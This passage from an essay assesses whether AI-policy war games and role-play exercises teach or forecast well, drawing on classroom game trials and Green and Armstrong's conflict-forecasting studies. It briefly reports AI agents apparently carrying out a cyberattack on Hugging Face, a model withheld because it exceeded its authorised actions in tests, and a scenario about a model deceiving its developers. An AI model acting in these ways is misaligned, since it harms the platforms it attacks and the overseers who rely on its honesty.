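Students who had the lesson before playing enjoyed the session as much as anyone, but their essays were no better than those of students who never played. An organiser who asked only whether participants found the session interesting would have rated both games a success.

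Playing first also had only a narrow benefit. Those who played first were better at explaining self-interest and how each farmer's choices affect the others, but not at explaining scarcity, answering multiple-choice questions or recognising unfamiliar dilemmas. They were also no more willing to support costly conservation policies.

When too few people arrived for a game, the researchers invited them to join the group that didn't play, so assignment to that group wasn't fully random. This doesn't affect the more interesting comparison, between the two groups that played. Students at the same table also influenced each other. If a tenth of the variation in scores came from the table, the 59 who played first would provide about as much information as 45 independent students. Even then, the gap of 0.74 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

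#### Games about the climate

*"Stickier" learning through gameplay*, a 2021 study, describes a smaller trial in which 41 adults in the Boston area were randomly assigned to play a card game about Arctic sea ice or read an illustrated article with similar content. Immediately afterwards, the two groups named about the same number of Arctic species that they had discovered. Four weeks later the totals were still similar (56 for players, 54 for readers), but players most often named plankton and algae, which they had learned about in the game, while readers most often named polar bears and seals, which most people already know.

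The players spent 40 minutes on the game, plus six minutes on a video about the rules, while the readers had 20 minutes with the article. The extra time could explain why the players remembered the new species. Players also reported learning slightly more about Arctic food chains than readers did, although the two groups had named the same number of species, which is a reason to be careful with players' own reports of how much they have learned.

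World Climate, a simulation of international climate negotiations, is closer in form to the AI games. *ClimarisQ* (Faranda, Taligrot and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have associated it with gains in knowledge and in players' intention to act. This association can't show whether a good lecture would have had the same effect, and players who intend to act may not do so.

Faranda and colleagues evaluated ClimarisQ, their own game about extreme weather, with much weaker methods, as they acknowledge. Seventy-seven players filled in a questionnaire, most of them well-educated adults who already knew about climate change. There was no test before the game and no comparison group. Many said they had learned no new facts, but several of those felt they better appreciated how complicated climate decisions are. Facilitators report something similar about AI games, and the evidence is weak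 in both cases because almost anybody will agree, after a difficult game, that the subject is complicated. A useful test would have to show that players handle the complications better than they did before.

### The debrief as a teaching method

The cattle game results offer some support for the debrief. The students who learned most played the game, heard an explanation and then played again. A debrief also provides the explanation after people have played, when they have made mistakes and want to know why.

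Crises during play also seem to have affected learning. In most of the tables' first games, at least one creek or forest came close to collapse. At those tables, students who had not yet had the lesson later scored 3.39 on social concepts, against 2.28 for those who had. At tables without a near-collapse, the scores were nearly the same, at 3.05 and 2.89. This suggests that students learn more from a crisis when they haven't already been told what to make of it, but Bush and colleagues looked for the pattern after the main analysis, so it needs confirmation.

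AI exercises often do the opposite and brief people thoroughly before they play. An organiser could try explaining only the rules, letting the group play two turns, stopping for half an hour of discussion and then restarting the game. Players could then use what they had just learned, which a debrief at the end of the day doesn't allow.

Games followed by discussion may also change what people do. Bush and colleagues cite a groundwater game in Andhra Pradesh, India, that was followed by community education and a debrief. Cooperation, local rule-making and the state of the groundwater all improved. Bush and colleagues describe such evidence as early and descriptive, but this case is the closest in the literature to evidence of better performance at work, because the players were farmers who shared a real water supply.

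The farmers could see whether the water table was recovering, but AI planners have no comparable way to check their decisions, which makes their debriefs harder to run. Bartels advises instructors to correct mistakes after open role-play, but they can only do this if they know what the mistakes were. When an AI game ends in a war over computing power, the facilitator may have strong opinions about why, but the game's rules already reflect those opinions.

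A more modest procedure starts before play, when each person writes down one prediction and the reason for it. After play, the facilitator reveals the secret moves, and the group picks the three or four events that decided the game. For each event, the players work out whether it came from someone's choice, a rule, a die roll or the facilitator's judgement. They then discuss whether it could happen in reality, starting with whoever thinks it couldn't.

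In the theft of Alphabet's research, for example, the Chinese team chose to attack, the rules let it do so in secret, and a lucky roll made the attack succeed. Alphabet had chosen not to spend an action on defence. The players can learn from these choices, but they should be more careful about learning from the attack's success, since another roll could have reversed it.

Many sessions don't leave enough time for this. A half-hour debrief for 12 people gives each of them two and a half minutes, and they spend much of that finding out what the other teams were doing.

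### What carries over to AI planners

The cattle game's lesson about self-interest and interdependence probably transfers best. A government or company that gains by moving faster while everyone shares the danger is like a farmer adding cattle. People who have felt that temptation in the game may recognise it sooner in a policy paper.

But the students' teachers knew that the cattle game was a social dilemma. Whether the race to AGI is one depends on how dangerous the technology is and how much the winner gains, and participants in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise disagreed about both. A game could therefore make people better at recognising social dilemmas but also more likely to mistake other situations for them.

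The same difficulty affects scoring. Martey and colleagues could place students on a scale where zero meant no bias, and Bush and colleagues gave points for naming and explaining four known features of a dilemma. Nobody can write such an answer key for whether the United States should nationalise an AI company in 2028. An examiner can check whether a plan considers how China might respond, but not whether the plan is right.

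The games also differ in their feedback. Players of the game against bias got an explanation of each error within minutes and then another puzzle. Players of an AI strategy game see one chain of events, which may turn out well despite a bad decision. Psychologists would expect people to learn less from such feedback, and nobody has shown that players of AI games can tell whether a good outcome came from a good decision.

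The participants differ too. Most of the controlled studies used students of about 20 who were new to the subject, and a senior official has less to gain from an introduction. Experts who filled in the ClimarisQ questionnaire often said they already knew the science. Experienced people may get much of the value of an AI game from hearing how a colleague from another ministry would react, which neither the puzzle game nor the card game could test.

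Tabletop exercises for emergencies are a middle case. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention cybersecurity training as one of their successful uses. A team preparing for ransomware can compare its response with a plan, known procedures and past incidents, so an observer can see whether it isolates the infected machines sooner the second time. Similar practical knowledge in AI planning, such as whom to call, who may order a shutdown and where the backup telephone is, should carry over fairly well. The evidence that play improves judgement about AI strategy is much weaker.

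What players learn may fade before they need it. The game against bias lost part of its advantage over the video within eight weeks, and an official might not face an AI crisis until years after playing, perhaps in a different job. This is a reason to hold short sessions every few months instead of one long one, although no study described here compared the two.

### Teaching or persuading

Intelligence Rising's designers have described its purpose in several ways. In 2020, Avin and colleagues wanted to train AI developers and policy professionals to reflect on and prepare for future social and ethical challenges. CSER says the game lets decision makers stress-test their assumptions. By 2025, the designers said its two purposes were to explore plausible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks from advanced AI.

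Those aims can conflict. Someone who stress-tests an assumption might find that it holds and become less worried, whereas raising awareness of catastrophe is meant to make people more worried. The game's rapid AI progress was also meant to lead players to a conclusion, that real progress might outpace their expectations. The designers write that they did not intend to convince anyone that the game's timetable was accurate. But an experience designed to lead people to a conclusion is persuasion, even if the conclusion is only that something might happen.

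The strongest defence of using a fast timetable is that, by the designers' own reckoning, it proved roughly right, so players who took it seriously were better prepared than those who dismissed it. Fire drills also persuade people, and nobody objects because people already agree that buildings catch fire, but in an AI game the size of the danger is part of what players are supposed to think about.

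An experience should change somebody's mind only if it would have gone differently in a different world. A disaster that follows from the odds the designers set would be just as likely in the game if real AI were quite safe, so it gives a player no reason to raise their estimate of the real risk, however upsetting it was. But if nobody at the table can say who has the authority to make a company wait, and it turns out that nobody in the real government can either, the game has led the player to a fact about the world that is a legitimate cause for concern.

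People who didn't take part can make the same mistake. Axios reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition leading to the reckless use of unsafe technology. A game whose rules encourage a race can illustrate how that might happen, but it can't validate the alarm.

Evidence from other games suggests that games don't always persuade their players. Players of the cattle game supported the same policies as everyone else, and the Arctic card game changed attitudes no more than the article did. However, all the participants in the Arctic study already believed that the climate was changing, so there was little room to persuade them. Martey and colleagues cite a study of *Darfur Is Dying*, a game designed to generate social change, in which players became more willing to help others than people who read a text with the same content.

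Organisers can reduce the danger by varying the premise. One group could play with rapid progress and another with a ten-year plateau, or organisers could roll dice to determine whether the most advanced system is easy or hard to control. The AI Futures Project already determines the AI's values this way. But if AI becomes powerful within a few years in every version, players never experience the future that sceptics expect.

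Open debriefs also help, provided the facilitator treats disagreement as information. Players of Intelligence Rising often objected to a future in which a single company became rich enough to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss this objection as a common misconception, though they allow that the players may have judged the market realistically. If a sceptical economist had helped to lead the debrief, they would probably not have called it a misconception.

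Players also deserve to know what assumptions a game makes, which of them experts dispute and who paid for the game. An organiser could put this on a one-page handout. Some may hesitate because people tend to resist a message more when they know it is meant to persuade them, but organisers who call their game training have little excuse for withholding this information.

### A trial that organisers could run

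An organiser who already holds many sessions could test most of this within a year by comparing three ways of spending the same half-day: playing a game, attending an expert briefing and reading a written scenario. All three would cover the same facts and end with a discussion of the same length, so that the game wouldn't be the only format with a debrief. The organiser would seat participants at tables of ten and randomly assign each table to one format. Anyone who didn't get the game could play it after the trial, which should stop people from dropping out in disappointment.

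Half the tables in each format would receive a version in which AI advances quickly, and half would receive one in which it advances slowly. Neither version contains evidence about the real speed, so if players given the fast version later expect AGI much sooner than players given the slow one, the premise has influenced their forecasts. If the two groups of players differed by 20 percentage points on the chance of AGI by 2035, and the two groups of readers differed by only eight, the game would be the more persuasive format.

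*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) provides a starting point for measuring beliefs. In the study, AI experts rated nine statements before and after a reading, including one that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". They used a five-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. The set includes statements on both sides, which makes it harder for participants to guess the desired answer. The trial would use the same statements before the session, just after it and eight weeks later.

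After eight weeks, each participant would also spend an hour alone on two short planning cases that none of the formats had covered. One would describe a serious threat, such as evidence that a foreign service has copied a company's most capable model, and the other would look alarming but need only a routine response. Examiners who didn't know which format a person had attended would mark the planning process, checking whether the participant anticipated how others would react, specified who must act and by when, scheduled slow tasks such as inspections early enough, and named the evidence that would change the recommendation.

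The minor case is included to distinguish judgement from alarm. Suppose 80% of the game's players recommend emergency powers in the serious case and 60% in the minor one, compared with 65% and 25% of people given a briefing. The players would have responded more strongly to the serious threat than the briefed group did, but been much worse at telling it apart from the minor one.

A trial of this kind is feasible, since it would need fewer people than the roughly 700 seats RAND filled in a year. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a difference as large as the one between the two groups that played the cattle game takes about 32 people per format. That rises to about 46 if 5% of the variation in scores comes from the table where people sat, and to 58 if a fifth of them also skip the later test. Six tables of ten for each format would be enough, or 180 people in all. Detecting a difference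 of half a standard deviation, which would still be worth having, would take about 360 in all.

The study is most likely to fail at the later test, because people may not return for it. If as few returned as in the study by Martey and colleagues, the organiser would have to recruit about twice as many people. Employers could prevent this by holding the planning cases during working hours as part of the training.

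Employers could also help measure the hardest outcome. Six months after the session, each participant's office could be asked to send any AI crisis plan it had written or revised to the same examiners for marking. Many offices would have nothing to send and others would refuse, so there would be few plans to compare. If people who only read the scenario did as well as the players on both the planning cases and the office plans, a ministry could train most of its staff with a document and keep the games for people who need to practise with one another.

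## Whether role-play predicts real decisions and events

Players also leave a game with expectations about what real governments and companies would do. The best evidence on whether role-play predicts such decisions correctly comes from research unrelated to AI. J. Scott Armstrong and Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher then at Victoria University of Wellington, gave people descriptions of real conflicts and asked them how each one ended.

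### Eight disguised conflicts

The descriptions used false names, and participants chose from three to six possible decisions. Some relied on their own judgement, and some were game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically. Others acted out the conflict in the roles of the people involved, usually for an hour or less, and the researchers treated each group's decision as its forecast.

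Green compared these methods on six conflicts in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002). In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005), Green added three more, dropped one in which the opposing parties never met, and combined the results for the other eight.

| Conflict | Chance | Students' own judgement | Game theorists | Role-play by students |
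|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists occupy a museum to win state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players demand 55% of clubs' revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| One telephone company tries to buy another | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| A steel company considers an expensive new technology | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
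| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Syria's new dam cuts the flow of the Euphrates into Iraq | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average share correct | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The role-players were right twice as often as anyone else. The game theorists did no better than students who only read the description, and game theorists with less than five years' experience did slightly better than those with more. The 77 academics, students and practitioners Green and Armstrong surveyed expected game theorists to do better, with median estimates of 50% correct for game theorists and 40% for role-play.

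A single role-play was still wrong 38% of the time. The most common decision across all the groups that played a conflict matched the real one in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, the artists' protest, it was only similar. The game theorists' most common prediction was right in three of the eight cases.

### The steel company, step by step

Green based the steel case on a television documentary about a decision at British Steel, which he renamed Zenith. Its managers had conflicting interests and had to decide whether to buy two new plants, one or none.

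He divided 170 students into 17 groups of ten. Each student read a description of one role, such as chairman, finance director or chief planner, and only then read about the company's situation. The chairman called a meeting, and the others could lobby each other beforehand. The groups had between half an hour and an hour, and some complained that this was too short, but all of them reached a decision.

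Ten of the 17 role-playing groups bought two plants, as British Steel had done. Only four of 18 game theorists predicted this, and ten predicted that the company would buy none.

In eight of the groups, students who considered themselves natural leaders played the chairman, and students good with numbers played the finance director or the chief planner. Five of these eight groups were right, as were five of the nine that cast these parts at random, so matching people to roles made little difference here.

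### Why acting out a conflict might help

According to Armstrong, these decisions are hard to forecast because they come at the end of a chain of reactions. If a union makes a demand, a forecaster has to guess the company's answer, then the union's response, and so on until they settle. One person can't keep track of all this, but in a role-play each participant only has to respond to what the others have just done.

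If that is right, knowing the roles shouldn't help unless people also act them out. Armstrong tested this by giving 48 pairs of participants the role descriptions for two of the conflicts and asking them to discuss the case from the parties' points of view. Their forecasts were almost identical to those of people who had never seen the roles.

Green and Armstrong (2009), in *Role thinking*, repeated the test on nine conflicts. They asked people to imagine themselves in each party's position and predict the outcome. Students were right 33% of the time, and postgraduates at a naval school, who had more expertise, were right 31% of the time. Guessing would have been right 28% of the time. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

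The conflict that Green later dropped fits this explanation less well. Participants play directors of the drug company Upjohn, who must decide what to do after medical scientists unanimously recommend withdrawing one of its products, but nobody plays the regulator. The game theorists did best, with 84% correct, which makes sense if role-play's main advantage is interaction between opponents. But the role-players, with 76% correct, still did far better than people using their own judgement, with 34%.

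Discussion within one side may also affect its decision. Armstrong describes a study in which 44 people voted individually as absent members of the Upjohn board, and 39% would have withdrawn the drug. None of the groups that met as a board withdrew it.

The distinction matters because in many AI exercises nobody plays the opponent. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, participants act out the American committee's discussion, so their choices may resemble a real committee's. But nobody plays China, so participants can only imagine themselves in its position, a method Green and Armstrong found barely better than guessing.

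### Objections and replies

Role-players beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts, which would happen by chance only once in 256 times if the two methods were equally good. So the advantage is probably real for conflicts like these, but its size is uncertain because there were only eight. The average advantage over students' own judgement was 31 percentage points. If the eight conflicts were a random sample, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 45.

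The conflicts weren't a random sample, however. Armstrong himself warned that researchers who look back at past conflicts may pick interesting ones with surprising outcomes. The table gives this worry some support. In the first three conflicts, people using their own judgement did worse than chance, which suggests that the real outcomes looked unlikely to a sensible reader.

Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, replied that role-play removed about the same share of errors in the easy conflicts as in the hard ones. This is reassuring, but the result doesn't cover conflicts the researchers never considered. A stricter check leaves out the three conflicts with surprising outcomes. In the other five, role-players were right 66% of the time and people using their own judgement 43%, an advantage of 23 points, compared with 31 across all eight.

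Critics also suggested that the conflicts were unsuitable for game theory. Green chose the three new conflicts to match types that game theorists had written about, and the game theorists' accuracy on these rose to 39%, against 63% for role-play. He acknowledges no sign that they built formal models, so he tested what they knew rather than the theory itself. Some who refused to take part told him that game theory isn't meant to predict what real people do.

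The fixed list of answers is a more serious limitation for applying the results to AI. For most of the conflicts, Green or Armstrong compiled the list after the conflict was over, so the right answer was always on it. In three of the eight cases, most of the people Green asked to rate the options thought none fully matched what had happened. The raters also scored how useful each option would have been as a forecast. Role-play averaged 6.6 out of 10, the game theorists 4.3 and random choice 4.1, so the ranking doesn't depend on the strict definition of a correct answer.

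The best protection against hindsight is to forecast before anyone knows the outcome, as Armstrong did with the football players. Six of ten role-plays ended in a strike, while only 27% of people using their own judgement predicted one. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* published his forecast in July 1982, well before the players went on strike. This is only one case, but nobody could have chosen it for its surprising outcome.

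The research most lacks independent replication. Armstrong had expected reviewers to reject Green's first paper, so with the editor's permission he promised to accept it if Green answered their substantive concerns reasonably. He then defended the paper in the same journal. Participants might also have behaved as the researchers hoped. Armstrong answered that people in experiments mostly want to look good, which should have helped the game theorists because they had given their names. But he wanted someone who believed in game theory to repeat the study. Three years later, Green could not find a comparison of the methods by anyone except himself and Armstrong, and the 2009 study was also theirs.

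### How far AI games are from these conflicts

Avin and colleagues cite this research to support their AI game, but they say role-play forecasts better "in certain situations". Most of the conflicts in the experiments had two sides and one decision. The setting was familiar and took about a page to explain. By contrast, the early AI games covered four to 16 years, and the facilitator decided how the technology developed.

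The number of decisions alone makes a large difference. Suppose an AI game reproduced each important decision correctly 62% of the time, as in the experiments. It would get two in a row right 38% of the time, four in a row 15%, and six in a row 6%. The real figures would probably be worse, because after the first mistake the players are responding to events that never happened, and they don't have a list of options that is sure to include the right answer.

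More parties also make a conflict harder to reproduce. Armstrong looked at the mock conventions that students at Washington and Lee University have held since 1908, role-playing many states, interest groups and politicians to predict a party's presidential candidate. From 1936 to 1984 the convention was right eight times out of 12, and picking the leader in the opinion polls at the time would have been right just as often. A game with four teams has fewer parties than these conventions but more than a pay dispute.

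The experiments give organisers some reason to think that role-play can work without real ministers. Armstrong thought that casting wasn't critical, and most of Green's role-players were students. For the nurses' dispute, Green also formed two groups of experienced negotiators, managers and mediators. Neither reached an agreement in an hour and a half, but both chose the real outcome when he asked how their talks would have ended. However, most students know roughly how a pay negotiation works, while far fewer know what the head of an AI laboratory would do with a system that nobody has built yet.

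Some decisions in AI policy resemble the conflicts in the experiments, such as a regulator and a company negotiating over access for outside inspectors with a deadline in two months. For such a case, Armstrong advises running about ten sessions, five with one written description and five with another, and holding more if the results differ greatly. Ten 80-minute sessions with four people each take about 53 hours of participants' time, roughly as much as one four-hour AI game with 13 players.

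### AI games and later events

Comparing longer AI games with what happened afterwards is much harder. Organisers rarely wrote down predictions, and people tend to remember the games that seem to have come true. Green gives an example from Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company whose executives role-played their competitors in a newly divided market. The executives ignored the results because they were so different from what they had expected. A manager later said that the exercise had "already foretold the future". It may well have done, but a company whose role-play turned out wrong would have had no reason to mention it.

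Intelligence Rising compares most favourably with real events on the speed of AI progress. Its designers deliberately made its technology tree fast, and the tree proved closer to events than they had expected. This is a reason to take fast progress seriously, but it isn't evidence that role-play predicts events, because the designers set the speed before anyone played. It also counts as only one successful forecast, even if many of the advances on the tree arrived on time, because they all depended on the same trend.

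The *AI 2027* team has graded its own predictions against events, which most scenario writers don't do. The grades show how well the finished scenario is holding up, but not whether the team's exercises improved it, because nobody has a version written without them. For its next scenario, the team could make this comparison by saving the draft from before the first exercise, listing the dated predictions in that draft and in the final version, and scoring both lists later.

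#### The attack on Hugging Face

In Robot Insurgency, the committee learns only after a week that AI agents were behind a cyberattack. It took about as long to identify the probable source of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

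The matching interval is a coincidence, since RAND chose the week for its script. The more interesting similarity is that people can learn of an attack before they know AI agents carried it out, as RAND's participants feared. But the real agents attacked a company's platform rather than a country's water and power supplies, and they belonged to a developer that could identify them. Agents that nobody controls would be harder to trace. The incident also doesn't test the participants' main fear, that a government would blame China and respond before discovering its mistake.

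RAND had also written several other scenarios. If each of nine scenarios independently had a 10% chance of resembling some event in the following year, the chance that at least one would do so is 61%. One resemblance is a good reason to reread the exercise's recommendations on attribution, but it does little to justify trusting the other eight scenarios more.

#### The model OpenAI held back

Another event seems to count against Intelligence Rising, in which no team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

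OpenAI's postponement of a product shows that AI companies sometimes wait, but the players faced a different choice. They believed that the first team to deploy would probably win everything, while OpenAI already had another advanced model on the market. Real companies also have to consider customers, courts and regulators, and players have few such reasons for caution in the game. The delay therefore suggests that the finding shouldn't be applied to ordinary releases. It is still unknown whether a company would wait if it thought that waiting meant losing the race.

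Readers can also easily read too much into the event, because it wasn't randomly chosen. A cancelled release makes the news, whereas a company that goes ahead despite a worrying test may never tell anyone. Someone might start out thinking it equally likely that companies hold back 7% or 50% of the models that raise serious concerns in testing. If they picked one of those models at random and found that the company had held it back, they should put the chance of the higher figure at 88% (0.50 ÷ 0.57). A news report of a cancelled release doesn't justify the same update. A fair comparison would need a list of all the models that raised such concerns, including those that companies released anyway.

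### How to score a game

Organisers could avoid most of these difficulties by recording forecasts in advance. The usual way to score them is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and a forecast that was certain and wrong scores 1.

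The steel case can serve as an example if the share of groups or people choosing an outcome counts as its probability. The company bought two plants, so the role-players' 59% for that outcome scores (0.59 − 1)², or 0.17. The game theorists' 22% scores 0.61, worse than the 0.44 for guessing evenly among the three options.

Armstrong converts role-plays into forecasts in the same way, so a strike in four of five sessions becomes an 80% chance of a strike. With so few sessions, adding one imaginary session with a strike and one without is safer. A strike in all five sessions then gives a forecast of 86% instead of 100%, which scores only slightly worse if there is a strike and avoids the worst possible score if there isn't.

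For a long AI game, the organiser would first turn the points where the story branches into questions about the real world. For example, the committee's vote in *AI 2027* on whether to keep using Agent-4 could become the question "Will a leading American AI company announce by 31 December 2027 that it has stopped using one of its own models internally because the model deceived its developers?" Besides the deadline, the question needs a source that will settle it and a definition of "leading". Questions that depend on an earlier event, such as how Washington would answer a Chinese treaty offer, are also worth asking, but the organiser has to discard them if that event never happens.

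Each participant would write down probabilities before the game and again afterwards. A second group, chosen at random from the same pool, would spend the same time reading and discussing a briefing, then answer the same questions. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Event by the deadline | Did it happen? | Players before | Players after | Non-players after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
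| A leading developer postpones a model over safety tests | Yes | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| The United States and China sign an AI treaty with inspections | No | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| A leading developer confirms the theft of a model | Yes | 40% | 70% | 45% |
| A government takes over an AI company | No | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Average Brier score | | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

In this example, the game made players better at forecasting theft and treaties and worse at forecasting delays and nationalisation. Overall, their forecasts did not improve and were slightly worse than those of people who never played. An organiser who had asked only about theft and treaties would have seen the players' average score improve from 0.23 to 0.05 and declared the game a success. Someone other than the organiser should therefore write the questions before play begins.

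Four questions are far too few for a reliable test. If the gap between the two groups' scores typically varied by about 0.15 from one question to the next, an organiser would need around 70 independent questions to have a good chance of detecting an average difference of 0.05. Many questions about AI aren't independent, because their answers all depend on how fast the technology advances. The organiser could add questions about elections, court cases and trade negotiations whose outcomes don't depend on that speed. Deadlines within a year would also help, because the answers would arrive in time to improve the game.
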